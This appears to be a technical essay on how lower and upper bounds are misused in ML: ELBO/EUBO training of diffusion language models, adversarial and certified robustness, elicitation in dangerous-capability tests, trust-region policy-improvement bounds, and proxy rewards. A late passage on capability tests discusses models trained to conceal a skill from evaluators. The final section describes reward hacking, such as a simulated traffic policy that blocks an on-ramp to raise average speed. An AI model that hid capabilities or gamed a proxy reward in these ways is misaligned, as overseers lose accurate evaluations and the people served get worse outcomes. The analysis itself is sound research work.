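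Without the constant, the formula can fall below the probability it is meant to bound. Suppose that when both blanks are empty, the model gives A a probability of 0.5 on the left and 0.2 on the right. Once the left token is A, it gives A a probability of 1.0 on the right, and once the right token is A, it gives A a probability of 0.1 on the left. The two orders produce AA with probabilities 0.50 and 0.02, as before, so the true probability is 0.26. The formula without the constant gives 0.18 with β = 1 and 0.22 with β = 1.5, the two settings used for SPG's main results.

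The theorem needs no constant if β is at least the number of tokens. In the two-token example, β = 2 gives the exact value, 0.26. For a 256-token reply, β would have to be at least 256. With β = 1.5 and 128 evenly spaced steps, the theorem's constant is about 212,000 nats, and it grows without limit as steps are added. A log-probability is never above zero, so the full bound is vacuous. Nobody can use it to say how rare a bad answer is or to prove that training made one rarer.

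Sampling weakens the bound further. The EUBO is the logarithm of an average, and training estimates that average from two randomly masked copies of the reply. Taking the logarithm of a sample estimate gives a value that is too low on average. With a = 0.9, b = 0.1 and β = 2, the exact EUBO for the token is −0.45. If each sample is equally likely to hit a or b, the two-sample estimate averages −0.82, which is below even the logarithm of the average probability, −0.69. With one sample, the estimate would average −1.20, which is the ELBO. Wang and colleagues tried a looser bound that sampling does not bias, but it gave worse results.

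The best-performing version also blends the EUBO and the ELBO in equal parts for bad replies. They justify this by proving that the best blend has a less variable gradient than either bound alone, although in practice they fix the proportions rather than calculate the best ones. A blend is not an upper bound and, like the ELBO, it can fall while a bad reply becomes more likely. In the two-token example with β = 2, an equal blend falls from −1.61 to −1.67 as the harmful reply becomes more likely. The ELBO falls much further, so blending weakens the incentive to make the harmful reply more likely but does not remove it.

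#### How much the upper bound helped

Wang and colleagues trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct, the same open model that Jiang and colleagues used. At 256 tokens, the blended version beat the best earlier methods by 27.0 points on Sudoku and 18.4 on Countdown, but by only 3.6 on GSM8K and 2.6 on MATH500, the two mathematics tests. These figures come from the training checkpoint with the best average test score. *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (Raajesh, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports a rerun of the public code that scored 83.9 on GSM8K instead of 86.1, which would cut the gain to 1.4 points.

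A better test of the upper bound changes only the treatment of bad answers. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three reply lengths. The Sudoku prompts include three solved puzzles, so those scores are not comparable with those from Jiang and colleagues' experiment.

| Treatment of bad answers | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 77.4 | 32.7 | 45.5 | 68.8 |
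| Lower the ELBO | 80.9 | 37.4 | 67.1 | 82.4 |
| Lower the EUBO | 81.6 | 36.7 | 69.3 | 86.1 |
| Lower the blend | 83.1 | 38.4 | 69.9 | 90.0 |

Penalizing bad answers with the ELBO, which is the wrong bound for this purpose, worked much better than not penalizing them. Switching to the EUBO improved results on three tasks and slightly worsened them on MATH500. A blend of the two bounds did best on every task, beating the ELBO by 1.0 to 7.6 points.

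On Countdown, the blend added only 2.8 points, so the upper bound explains little of the 18.4-point gain. Masking the training replies in blocks mattered more. Wang and colleagues did this to match the way the model writes, and it raised the Countdown score by 7.1 points for the blend and 23.9 for the pure EUBO, compared with random masking.

They also tried keeping the inequality valid without an upper bound by adding a constant to the rewards so that none is negative. Training then raises the ELBO of every reply, and raises it more for better replies. With the simpler of two training algorithms, this scored 33.8 on MATH500 and 25.4 on Countdown, far below the version that lowered the ELBO of bad answers. So although the proof requires a bound in the right direction, having one does not make a method work well.

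A "lower bound" in a paper's abstract can also be a bound on the wrong quantity. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-Guided Policy Optimization for Memory-efficient RL of Diffusion Large Language Models*, maximize a lower bound that equals its target at the current policy. But in that target, the ELBO has already replaced the log-probability of both good and bad replies. The bound saves memory, which lets them average over 16 or 32 masked copies instead of two or four. More copies give a more accurate estimate of the ELBO, but they do not close the gap between the ELBO and the log-probability, because that gap depends on the model. The method did well in their tests, with 87.5% on Countdown against 84.8% for an earlier ELBO method, but its lower bound does not show whether bad answers became rarer.

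Raajesh and colleagues avoid bounding the reply's probability by using the probability of the path that produced it, which is a product of known terms. The reward depends only on the finished reply, so training can treat the whole path, including the order in which the model fills the blanks, as the action. They still merge steps to save computation, which introduces an approximation. At 256 tokens, the method scored 85.9 on GSM8K and 42.2 on MATH500, about two points above SPG on each.

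### Attacks as lower bounds on harm

The same reversal appears when people test a system by trying to break it. An image classifier may label a photograph correctly but fail on an adversarial example, a copy altered too slightly for a person to notice. The harm to keep low is the worst-case loss, the largest error that any permitted change to an image could cause, averaged over the images. A typical rule permits each colour value to change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

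Computing the worst-case loss exactly takes too long for most networks, so testers run an attack, which searches for a damaging change. The true worst case is at least as high as any loss the attack finds, so the attack gives a lower bound on harm. If a classifier survives, testers know only that this search failed.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave the gap a name:

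obscurity = true worst-case loss − loss found by the attack.

A model has high obscurity if the attack misses many of its damaging inputs. A design can cause obscurity by making these inputs harder to find without removing them. We can't tell such a model from a robust one by its score after an attack.

They tested five published defences with stronger searches. Four had kept between 15% and 75% accuracy in the original style of evaluation but fell to 10% or less, including one that went from 75% to zero. These results are still lower bounds on obscurity, because a better search might find more failures.

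The fifth defence was adversarial training, in which the developer runs an attack at each training step and trains the network on the altered images. It kept its accuracy of about 47%. The original attack failed but a different kind of search succeeded on only 0.2% of images. Adversarial training minimizes a lower bound on harm, which the rule warns against, but it seems to have reduced the harm itself. This is probably because the attack was close to the best possible one for these networks, so the gap between the bound and the actual harm had little room to grow. Uesato and colleagues called their evidence for this "far from conclusive".

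They suggest asking whether the test would find damaging inputs if the model had any. This is a question about the gap, and testers can often answer part of it in advance. For instance, if an attack relies on a property that the defence removes, they learn very little from its failure.

### Proving robustness from above

An upper bound on worst-case loss removes the dependence on the attacker's skill. The simplest widely used method for computing one is interval bound propagation (IBP). It starts with the range of permitted values for each pixel, then calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values that each unit could take. If the lowest possible score for the right label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no permitted change can alter the answer.

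The ranges are often too wide because IBP treats each unit as if it could reach its extreme independently of the others. Suppose two units both copy an input that lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the network's margin of safety is 0.1 plus the first unit minus the second. The units are always equal, so the margin is always 0.1 and the answer is safe. IBP calculates the lowest margin using 0.9 for the first unit and 1.1 for the second, which gives −0.1, so it fails to certify the answer. Apart from rounding errors or bugs in the program, IBP never certifies an unsafe answer.

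Certified training lowers an upper bound of this kind, which pushes the network towards a form that a verifier can handle. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) compared networks trained against attacks with networks trained for certification, all with the same seven-layer design. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in 10 classes, and TinyImageNet is a harder one. The table gives the percentage of images that each network classifies correctly when the images are unchanged, after a strong set of attacks, and provably under every permitted change.

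| Images and permitted change | Training | Ordinary accuracy | After attacks | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | Against attacks | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | For certification | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | Against attacks | 73.55 | 41.99 | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | For certification | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step | Against attacks | 46.78 | 33.16 | about 0 |
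| TinyImageNet, 1 step | For certification | 40.06 | 31.14 | 28.19 |

A network's true accuracy under the worst permitted changes lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy after attacks. For the certified CIFAR-10 network with 8 steps, it is between 35.84% and 36.69%, a range of less than one percentage point. For the network trained against attacks, it is between about 0 and 41.99%. The lower figure is rough because the verifier failed to prove any of the first ten images robust within its limit of 1,000 seconds, which does not mean that a damaging change exists for any of them.

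The network trained against attacks may well be the more robust of the two. Certification gives the other network a guaranteed minimum for its robustness, but here its ordinary accuracy is 19.86 points lower. The difference is 9.46 points with 2 steps and less than one point on the MNIST digits.

#### Train on a mixture, then verify

The best certified training methods do not minimize a true upper bound either. On CIFAR-10 with 2 steps, training on IBP gave 67.49% ordinary and 55.99% certified accuracy. Melis and colleagues got 79.21% and 65.08% by combining the IBP loss with a loss on attacked images. The combined loss lies somewhere between a lower and an upper bound, so a low value proves nothing. Tighter upper bounds make training harder and give consistently worse networks than the loose IBP bound, much as Rainforth and colleagues found when they tightened the ELBO.

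This resembles SPG's blend, but Melis and colleagues run a separate verifier on the trained network that uses only sound bounds. The certificate therefore does not depend on how the network was trained. SPG has no such final check, so once its training bound stops being an upper bound, nothing else in the method limits the probability of a bad answer.

Verification takes a lot of time. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) spent 1,311 hours verifying one method's CIFAR-10 networks, with 2 steps of permitted change and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced the total to 208 hours and did not change how the methods compared.

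Kaulen and colleagues also found that the field has advanced less than its papers suggest. With 8 steps of permitted change, well-tuned versions of the oldest methods are still competitive, and performance has stalled. Researchers commonly tune their training settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, every method did worse. Each certificate remains valid for its own image, but the share of new images that could be certified is lower than the published percentages imply.

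A certificate also covers only the changes the rule permits. Rotating a photograph or putting a sticker on the object usually exceeds a limit of 8 steps per colour value. Certifying 35.84% of the images still leaves almost two thirds without a guarantee.

### Tests of dangerous capability

Developers test language models for skills that could help someone do serious harm, such as attacking computer networks. The best score in these tests is a lower bound on what the model can do, because a better prompt, more attempts, additional tools or further training might raise it. A high score is therefore good evidence of danger, but a low score is weak evidence of safety unless the testers have reason to think these changes would not raise it much.

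Elicitation is the process of getting a model to show its full ability. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that doesn't describe the elicitation is a claim about one test configuration. It cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that on certain agentic tasks, differences in elicitation changed capabilities much more than differences between model versions did. Apollo Research, another evaluator, has observed that models often fail a task without tools but succeed with better support.

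Some developers allow for this with a safety buffer. Google DeepMind's framework uses "early warning evaluations", which raise an alert before a model reaches the capability level the company considers critical. The company aims to test models with the kinds of tools and other aids that users will probably add. If progress suggests that the buffer has become too small, the company may lower the alert threshold or test more often.

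Suppose a developer considers a score of 60% dangerous and sets the alert at 40%. A model that scores 35% passes. The buffer turns the lower bound into an assumed upper bound:

true capability ≤ best score found + 20 points.

The conclusion is sound if better elicitation cannot add more than 20 points. If a criminal could raise the score from 35% to 65% with better tools, the model was already dangerous when it passed. The METR finding suggests that a developer should not base the buffer only on how much scores rose from one model to the next, because elicitation may make a bigger difference.

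*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the framework half marks on this point. It credits the company with recognising the need for caution in case others put more effort into elicitation. But it finds no justification for believing that the company's methods match what attackers might try, and it notes that "we seek to equip the model" expresses an intention rather than a commitment. Without that justification, the upper bound is only as reliable as the judgement used to set the size of the buffer.

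Removing dangerous knowledge from a model raises the same difficulty. If the model no longer answers a set of test questions, the developer knows only that those questions fail to bring the knowledge out. Another wording or a little retraining might still recover it. Training the model to fail the test makes the score even less informative, because the model can score low either by losing the knowledge or by becoming less likely to reveal it. Testers can gather some evidence on whether their methods would find hidden knowledge by training a model to conceal a skill they know it has, then checking whether a separate team can recover it. If the team fails, a low score from the same methods on another model is not good evidence that the other model lacks the skill.

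## Policy-improvement bounds and their size for long tasks

Reinforcement learning also has a touching lower bound, on expected reward, and papers about training language models still rely on it. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) uses it to conclude that raising the surrogate "guarantees monotonic improvement in the true return" as long as the policy does not move too far. The theorem is correct if we take the reward as given. But the distance it allows the policy to move shrinks quickly as tasks get longer. For answers of several thousand tokens, that distance is thousands of times smaller than the limits people set in practice.

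### The performance-difference identity

Suppose a policy writes an answer one token at a time and receives a reward at the end. At any point in the answer, the *value* is the average reward if the old policy writes the rest. A token's *advantage* is how much it changes the value. If the value is 0.50 at the start and 0.60 after the first token, and the second token ends the answer with a reward of 0, the advantages are +0.10 and −0.60. They add up to −0.50, which is the reward minus the starting value. The advantages add up this way for every answer, because the value after one token is the value before the next.

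Now let the new policy write the answers, but keep using the old policy's values. The average reward is then J(new) and the average starting value is J(old), so

J(new) − J(old) = average, over the new policy's answers, of the sum of the old policy's advantages.

This is the performance-difference identity, which researchers credit to Kakade and Langford (2002), *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. It is exact no matter how much the two policies differ. The course notes *Performance Difference Lemma* use the same step-by-step recursion to prove it for tasks where the environment also responds randomly, as it does for a robot.

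Using the identity directly would require fresh answers from every candidate policy. In training, developers have a batch of answers from the old policy. They take the partly written answers from that batch and ask which token the new policy would choose next at each point. The result is the surrogate gain, G:

G = average, over the old policy's partial answers, of the sum of the advantages of the new policy's next tokens.

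Suppose a coding agent makes two changes to a program, and can make each one carefully or as a quick fix. The reward is 0.5 with no quick fixes, 0.6 with one because it saves time, and 0 with two because they conflict. The old policy makes each change as a quick fix 10% of the time and earns 0.513 on average. A new policy does so 50% of the time. In the old policy's data, only 10% of second changes follow a quick fix, so conflicts look rare and the estimated gain G is +0.024. But the new policy actually earns 0.425 on average, 0.088 less than the old one.

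### The penalty for moving

A guarantee needs a limit on the error in G. The usual measure of movement is total variation (TV) distance, the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The TV distance for the coding agent is 0.4 at each step. Let ε be the largest TV distance across all contexts, where a context is the prompt plus everything written so far.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, build the limit from two factors, for rewards between 0 and 1. The old policy's average advantage is zero in every context. The new policy has moved at most ε of the probability, so its average advantage is at most 2ε in either direction. The second factor is the difference between the partial answers the two policies produce. By token t, the TV distance between them is at most (t − 1)ε. The error at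 token t is at most twice the product of these factors, and adding up over T tokens gives

J(new) ≥ J(old) + G − 2T(T − 1)ε².

The right-hand side is a lower bound on J that equals J at the old policy, where G and ε are both zero. For small steps, G grows in proportion to the step size and the penalty grows with its square, so a small enough step in a direction that increases G is certain to increase J.

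For the coding agent, T is 2 and the penalty is 4ε². The bound proves an improvement for any quick-fix rate above 10% and below 11.5%. The true reward peaks at a rate of 14.3% and stays above its old level up to a rate of 18.6%. The bound still holds at a rate of 50%, but the penalty there is 0.64, which makes the bound useless.

### Trust region policy optimization

Some tasks, such as keeping a robot walking, have no fixed end. For these, researchers usually discount future rewards, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t as much as an immediate one, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the weight halves about every 69 steps, and all the weights add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100. This total takes the place of the task length T.

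Kakade and Langford proved the first bound of this kind for a cautious update, in which the agent mostly follows the old policy and uses a new one on a small share of steps. Suppose γ is 0.99, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the new policy's average advantage is 0.1. Under their formula, the agent uses the new policy on one step in 4,000, and the guaranteed improvement is 0.00125 on a scale from 0 to 1. They note that the bound is exact for some two-state examples, so a better proof cannot remove the penalty in general.

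Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the result from mixtures to any pair of policies. Their bound is

J(new) ≥ J(old) + G − C × (largest KL divergence in any situation), with C = 4Aγ/(1 − γ)²,

where A is the largest advantage, ignoring its sign. For γ = 0.99, C is 39,600 × A. For γ = 0.9 it is only 360 × A, and for γ = 0.999 it is about 4 million × A.

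Suppose A is 1, rewards are at most 1 per step, and the KL divergence reaches 0.01 in some situation. The penalty is then 396, although the highest possible total reward is 100. In the version of the bound that uses TV distance, again with A = 1, G is at most 200 times the largest TV distance, and the penalty is 39,600 times the square of that distance. If the new policy moves more than about half a percentage point of probability in any situation, the penalty exceeds the largest possible G, and the bound cannot prove an improvement.

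### What practical methods leave out

Schulman and colleagues acknowledged that with the theoretical value of C "the step sizes would be very small", so the algorithm they used, TRPO, departs from the theorem. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) departs further. Schulman and others introduced it in 2017, and it became standard for language models.

| | The theorem | TRPO in practice | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
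| Measure of movement | KL divergence | KL divergence | Probability ratio of the sampled token |
| Where it applies | Every situation | Average over visited situations | Each sampled token |
| How it restrains the update | Subtracts C × KL from G | Sets a fixed limit on KL | Ignores the token's gradient once the ratio leaves a band |
| Advantages | Exact | Estimated from samples | Estimated from samples |

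TRPO replaces the penalty with a fixed KL limit, so the algorithm no longer compares G with the possible error. It takes the step with the highest G inside the limit, and that step can make the policy worse. In the experiments, these steps usually improved the policy anyway, and limiting the average KL worked about as well as limiting the maximum.

Later theory partly closed the gap. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) derived a bound whose penalty uses the average divergence. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) used a bound of this type to show that performance can fall in one TRPO step by at most an amount that depends on the KL limit. This result is useful, but it is weaker than a guarantee that performance will improve.

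PPO computes the ratio of the new probability to the old one for each sampled token, rather than measuring the full divergence. If the ratio leaves a band such as 0.8 to 1.2 in the direction the update is pushing, the token stops contributing to the gradient. Other tokens still change the same network, so that token's ratio can keep drifting.

On average, this ratio differs from 1 by twice the TV distance. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes PPO's rule as a limit on a noisy, single-sample estimate of this distance. In the paper's example of how the rule goes wrong, PPO allows a token's probability to fall from 0.99 to 0.80 because the ratio is 0.81, even though 19 percentage points of probability have moved. When a rare token rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, only about one percentage point moves, but PPO clips the change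 because the ratio is 100.

### Surrogate and true reward in experiments

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018), Ilyas and colleagues compared the surrogate with the true reward as the policy's parameters varied. One of their tests used TRPO on a simulated humanoid robot. Early in training, the surrogate and the reward rose and fell in roughly the same places. Later, with the amount of data people typically use, the surrogate predicted the reward much less well. *Towards Combining On-Off-Policy Methods for Real-World Applications* (2019) summarizes two more findings by Ilyas and colleagues. The estimated gradients correlated poorly with the true ones, especially late in training and on harder tasks. The networks that estimate values were also inaccurate, and using them reduced gradient noise only slightly.

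Since the theory leaves out these errors, it could not explain why the methods worked as well as they did. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found much of the explanation in implementation details that papers mentioned only in passing or left out. These details accounted for most of PPO's advantage over TRPO, more than PPO's clipping rule did.

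Later work on language models found that limiting how far the policy moves matters even where no theorem applies. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. Methods without a limit collapsed, even though the learning rates were very low. Qi and colleagues' method, DPPO, blocks updates that would increase the divergence of a token's distribution once that divergence exceeds a threshold. It came close to 100% accuracy.

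The reference point also mattered. Many programs measure movement from a recomputed copy of the old policy, because the software that generates answers gives slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. When Qi and colleagues switched DPPO to a recomputed copy, its training collapsed. This fits the theory, which measures movement from the policy that produced the data.

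In a search for the weakest restriction that prevents collapse, it was enough to block an update when the answer was bad and the sampled token's probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. These cases made up no more than 0.5% of updates. A threshold of 0.8 did not prevent collapse. So a small number of extreme updates against bad answers caused most of the damage, and a very loose limit prevented it. But the bound doesn't support a limit of 0.5, because even for a two-token answer, the penalty term at ε = 0.5 is 1, the entire range of the reward.

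### Rewards without a discount

Developers do not usually discount rewards when training language models, because the reward often depends on whether the finished answer is right. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward at the end of a 4,096-token answer would be worth only about 10^−18 of its full value when computed from the first token.

Li, Tsu and colleagues (2026), in *Fibration Policy Optimization*, proved how this affects TRPO's trust region, the set of policies close enough to the old one for TRPO's guarantee to cover them. The region's radius in TV distance is (1 − γ)/(8γ), which is about 0.0013 at γ = 0.99. Without a discount (γ = 1), the radius is zero, so the region contains only the old policy and the theorem permits no update.

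They think the result rules out the classical radius for language models, but they still consider the trust-region structure a valuable design guide, with the radius as a setting to tune. They also prove that a form of clipping in which all the actions in a situation share one budget gives the same update as a sample-based version of TRPO, and they derive PPO and similar methods by relaxing it. This is a sensible way to design an algorithm, but once a developer picks the radius by trial and error, the evidence that the policy will improve comes from the trials.

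Papers still start from the discounted theorem. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extends it to a family of divergences, including chi-squared, and applies the resulting method to language models. The best version of the method beat a standard one by up to 50% on mathematics and 14% on coding. The penalty still has (1 − γ)² in the denominator, so it is infinite without a discount (γ = 1).

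The collapse comes from the discounted formula, which covers tasks that never end. An answer has a maximum length, and for a fixed length T the penalty 2T(T − 1)ε² is finite, but its size is still a problem.

### An answer of 4,096 tokens

Li, Liu and colleagues worked out a realistic case in December 2025 and revised the paper in 2026. The answer has 4,096 tokens, the reward is between 0 and 1, and the KL divergence between the old and new policies is at most 0.0001 in every context. (They average the log ratio over the old policy's tokens.) Pinsker's inequality, which limits the square of the TV distance to half the KL divergence, turns the classical penalty into

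T(T − 1) × KL = 4,096 × 4,095 × 0.0001 ≈ 1,677.

Expected reward can't change by more than 1, so this limit is vacuous. The paper describes the classical bounds as acceptable for control tasks of about 100 steps, but with the same divergence, the formula gives 0.99 for 100 steps, which is still barely informative.

Much of the excess comes from one step in the proof. A KL divergence of 0.0001 allows a TV distance of about 0.007 per token. The classical argument adds these distances up, so by the last token the two policies' partial answers could be 29 apart. But a TV distance is never more than 1. Li, Liu and colleagues instead add up the KL divergences, which come to at most 0.41, and apply Pinsker's inequality to the total. This limits the TV distance to 0.45. The resulting penalty, which they call the Pinsker-marginal bound, is

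(4/3) × T^1.5 × KL ≈ 35.0.

They reach lower figures by making further assumptions about how much the policies differ over the answer as a whole.

| Bound | Assumptions beyond KL ≤ 0.0001 per token | Limit on the error in G |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | None | 1,677 |
| Pinsker-marginal | None | 35.0 |
| Mixed, using KL | KL of 0.01 over the whole answer | 8.2 |
| Mixed, using TV | TV of 0.005 per token and 0.05 over the whole answer | 4.1 |

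The lowest figure, 4.1, is 409 times smaller than the classical one, but the bound is still vacuous. If G is 0.02, it places the change in expected reward between −4.08 and +4.12, a wider range than the −1 to +1 already known. The paper nevertheless presents the result as the first non-vacuous guarantee of improvement for long tasks.

The assumptions in the bottom row directly support a much stronger conclusion. If the TV distance over whole answers is 0.05, the average of any reward between 0 and 1 can change by at most 0.05, so a model that scored 0.60 before the update must score at least 0.55 after it. Even the per-token KL limit alone, which produced the figure of 1,677, limits the change to 0.45. These limits are informative about how far the score can fall, but they cannot show that the model improved, because they also hold for updates that make it worse. To prove an improvement with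 the 4.1 bound, G would have to exceed 4.1, although the real gain could be no more than 0.05.

For a 4,096-token answer, the Pinsker-marginal bound falls below 1 only if the KL divergence in every context is under 0.0000029. Proving an improvement when G is 0.01 would require a divergence a hundred times smaller. In their experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model, Li, Liu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.05, which is about 17,000 times 0.0000029. At that threshold, with TV distances capped at 1, the bound for an answer of this length is about 2,600.

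### Contexts that nobody samples

All the table's limits on G's error also require the per-token limit to hold in every context the old policy could reach. Samples cannot establish this, because a training run samples only a tiny fraction of those contexts.

A low average KL divergence doesn't guarantee a low maximum. Suppose the two policies are identical except in one context, which comes up once in a million answers. If the KL divergence there is 1, the average is one in a million. Making the context rarer lowers the average further but leaves the maximum at 1. Li, Liu and colleagues use this construction to prove that no formula can derive a limit on the maximum from the average. A sample of 10,000 answers has only about a 1% chance of including the context. The theorem no longer applies when its condition is broken, but the update isn't necessarily bad, because the context in this example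 is too rare to change expected reward by more than a millionth.

Exceptions should be expected in practice because the programs that generate answers and the programs that train the model round numbers differently. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some parts of the network, a tiny rounding difference can change which parts are used. Li, Liu and colleagues describe a case in which a token has a probability of 0.9 in one program and about 0.001 in the other.

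### What masking can and cannot do

Trust region masking checks the KL divergence at every token of each sampled answer and excludes the whole answer from the update if the divergence exceeds a threshold at any token. Li, Liu and colleagues point out that excluding only individual tokens would not restore the guarantee, because the divergence is a property of the two policies and doesn't change when tokens are excluded.

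The same objection applies to masking whole answers, as the paper acknowledges. Masking does nothing if the condition holds in every reachable context, because no answer then exceeds the threshold. If the condition fails, masking does not make it hold. The surrogate gain on the remaining answers then differs from G, and the error bound is also invalid. The difference can be large even if masking removes very few answers, because the removed answers have extreme probability ratios.

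They see two legitimate uses for masking. It makes the gradient less noisy by removing extreme answers, and it tests the condition through the share of answers that pass, which they recommend keeping above 70%. That level is reasonable as a warning sign, but at 70% three answers in ten are counterexamples, and a single one refutes the condition because each rejected answer contains a reachable context above the threshold.

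Masking also removes long answers more often than short ones. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, 90% of 1,000-token answers are kept, but only 66% of 4,096-token answers are. The paper proposes variants that correct for length.

#### A guarantee without the condition

Li, Liu and colleagues also prove an inequality that needs no assumption about unseen contexts:

J(new) − J(old) ≥ G(kept) − B − r − D.

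G(kept) is the surrogate gain on the answers that pass masking, B is a limit on the error in that gain, r is the share of answers that masking rejects, and D is the TV distance over whole answers. Developers can observe r directly. At a pass rate of 70%, r already lowers the bound by 0.30.

Obtaining B can also make the error bound large. One way to obtain it is to keep only answers in which the logarithm of every token's probability ratio stays within some limit τ. The error bound then includes a factor that can reach e^(Tτ) − 1, which is about 59 for T = 4,096 tokens and τ = 0.001.

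This inequality can also never prove an improvement, though it can limit a loss. The kept answers' contribution to expected reward changes by at most D, so G(kept) is at most B + D, and the right-hand side is at most −r. The paper suggests that a large enough G(kept) would guarantee a gain, but G(kept) cannot be that large.

Qi and colleagues' bound based on average divergence has the same weakness. For rewards between −1 and 1, it is

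J(new) − J(old) ≥ G − 4V,

where V is the TV distance added up along each answer and averaged over the old policy's answers. But G cannot exceed 2V, so the right-hand side is never above −2V. It avoids the factor of T², and developers can estimate V from samples, but it only limits how much worse the new policy could be.

### A tighter bound and better scores

Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, take a different approach to long answers. A change to an early token affects everything after it, while a change to the last token affects nothing else. Their method, CPPO, sets stricter limits on early tokens and gives each answer a running budget for its average divergence. For rewards between −1 and 1, the penalty in their bound is

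2T(T − 1) × δ × b / w,

where δ is the TV limit for the first token, b is the budget, and w is the weight on the last token (a lower weight means a looser limit).

For one 1.7-billion-parameter model, Mao and colleagues set δ to 0.15, b to 0.015 and w to 0.8, with answers of up to about 8,000 tokens. With T = 8,192, the penalty is about 377,000, roughly an eighth of the 3 million that a uniform limit of 0.15 gives. Capping TV distances at 1, a simpler method used by Li, Liu and colleagues, would reduce the uniform-limit penalty to below 5,000. All three penalties are large enough to make their bounds vacuous. Blocking an update, like masking, also does not force the policies to satisfy the limits that the theorem assumes.

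The table shows the percentage accuracy of four versions of the Qwen3 model on three years of a mathematics competition. GRPO is a variant of PPO that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. "Base" models have only been pre-trained.

| Method | 1.7B | 1.7B Base | 8B Base | 30B Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.91 | 8.89 | 23.96 | 38.19 |
| DPPO | 28.19 | 10.90 | 28.89 | 49.23 |
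| Masking by maximum KL | 25.21 | 9.72 | 26.73 | 20.27 |
| Masking by average KL | 26.87 | 11.70 | 27.98 | 48.96 |
| CPPO | 31.88 | 12.78 | 31.11 | 54.79 |

Masking by the maximum is closest to the condition in Li, Liu and colleagues' theorem, but on the largest model it scored far below ordinary GRPO. Masking by the average cannot establish that condition, but it beat masking by the maximum on all four models. Mao and colleagues report each method's best score during training and picked the best checkpoint using the same questions, so all of these scores are probably a little high.

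CPPO did best throughout, and a further test suggests that the theory helped. When Mao and colleagues assigned the same token limits to positions at random, accuracy fell. The strict limits worked better on early tokens, as the derivation suggested. This is good evidence for Li, Tsu and colleagues' view of the theory as a design guide, even though CPPO's own bound allows for an error of 377,000.

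## Bounding true reward through a correlated proxy

The policy-improvement bounds are stated for a given reward, even if it is only a proxy. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) assume only that the proxy and the true reward are correlated on the behaviour of a base policy, and from this they derive a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. Few alignment papers state such a bound as clearly, which makes it easier to see what a developer would have to know before relying on it.

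### Proxies that can never mislead

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gives an earlier, much stricter definition, under which a proxy is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward.

Suppose a robot's owner cares equally about a clean kitchen and a clean bathroom, but the proxy counts only the kitchen. If the robot either always cleans a room or never does, there are four possible policies, and the proxy is unhackable because cleaning the kitchen adds as much true reward as neglecting the bathroom can take away. If the robot can also clean each room with some probability, the proxy becomes hackable. A policy that cleans both rooms 60% of the time has a lower proxy reward than one that cleans the kitchen 61% of the time and never cleans the bathroom, although the owner would much prefer the first.

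This happens in general because expected reward is a linear function of the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each situation and takes each action there. If two linear functions point in different directions, some change in the occupancy measure raises one and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues proved that no useful unhackable proxy exists over the set of all stochastic policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the theorem as a requirement that an unhackable proxy rank policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards is constant. For a finite set of policies, a non-trivial unhackable proxy does exist, except in a degenerate case where the policies' visit counts all lie on one line.

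*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition "particularly strict" and applies it only to the optimized policy and a reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues also compare the optimized policy with a single reference point.

### Correlation under the base policy

In their definition, a proxy is *r-correlated* if it has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward over the situations the base policy visits and the actions it takes there. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

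One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few computer-controlled cars share a road with simulated human drivers. The true reward is a short average commute, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary driving. But a policy trained on speed alone stops a car on the on-ramp, so motorway traffic flows freely while the cars behind it wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the behaviour hardly affects the correlation, and the definition allows the two rewards to differ by any amount when it happens.

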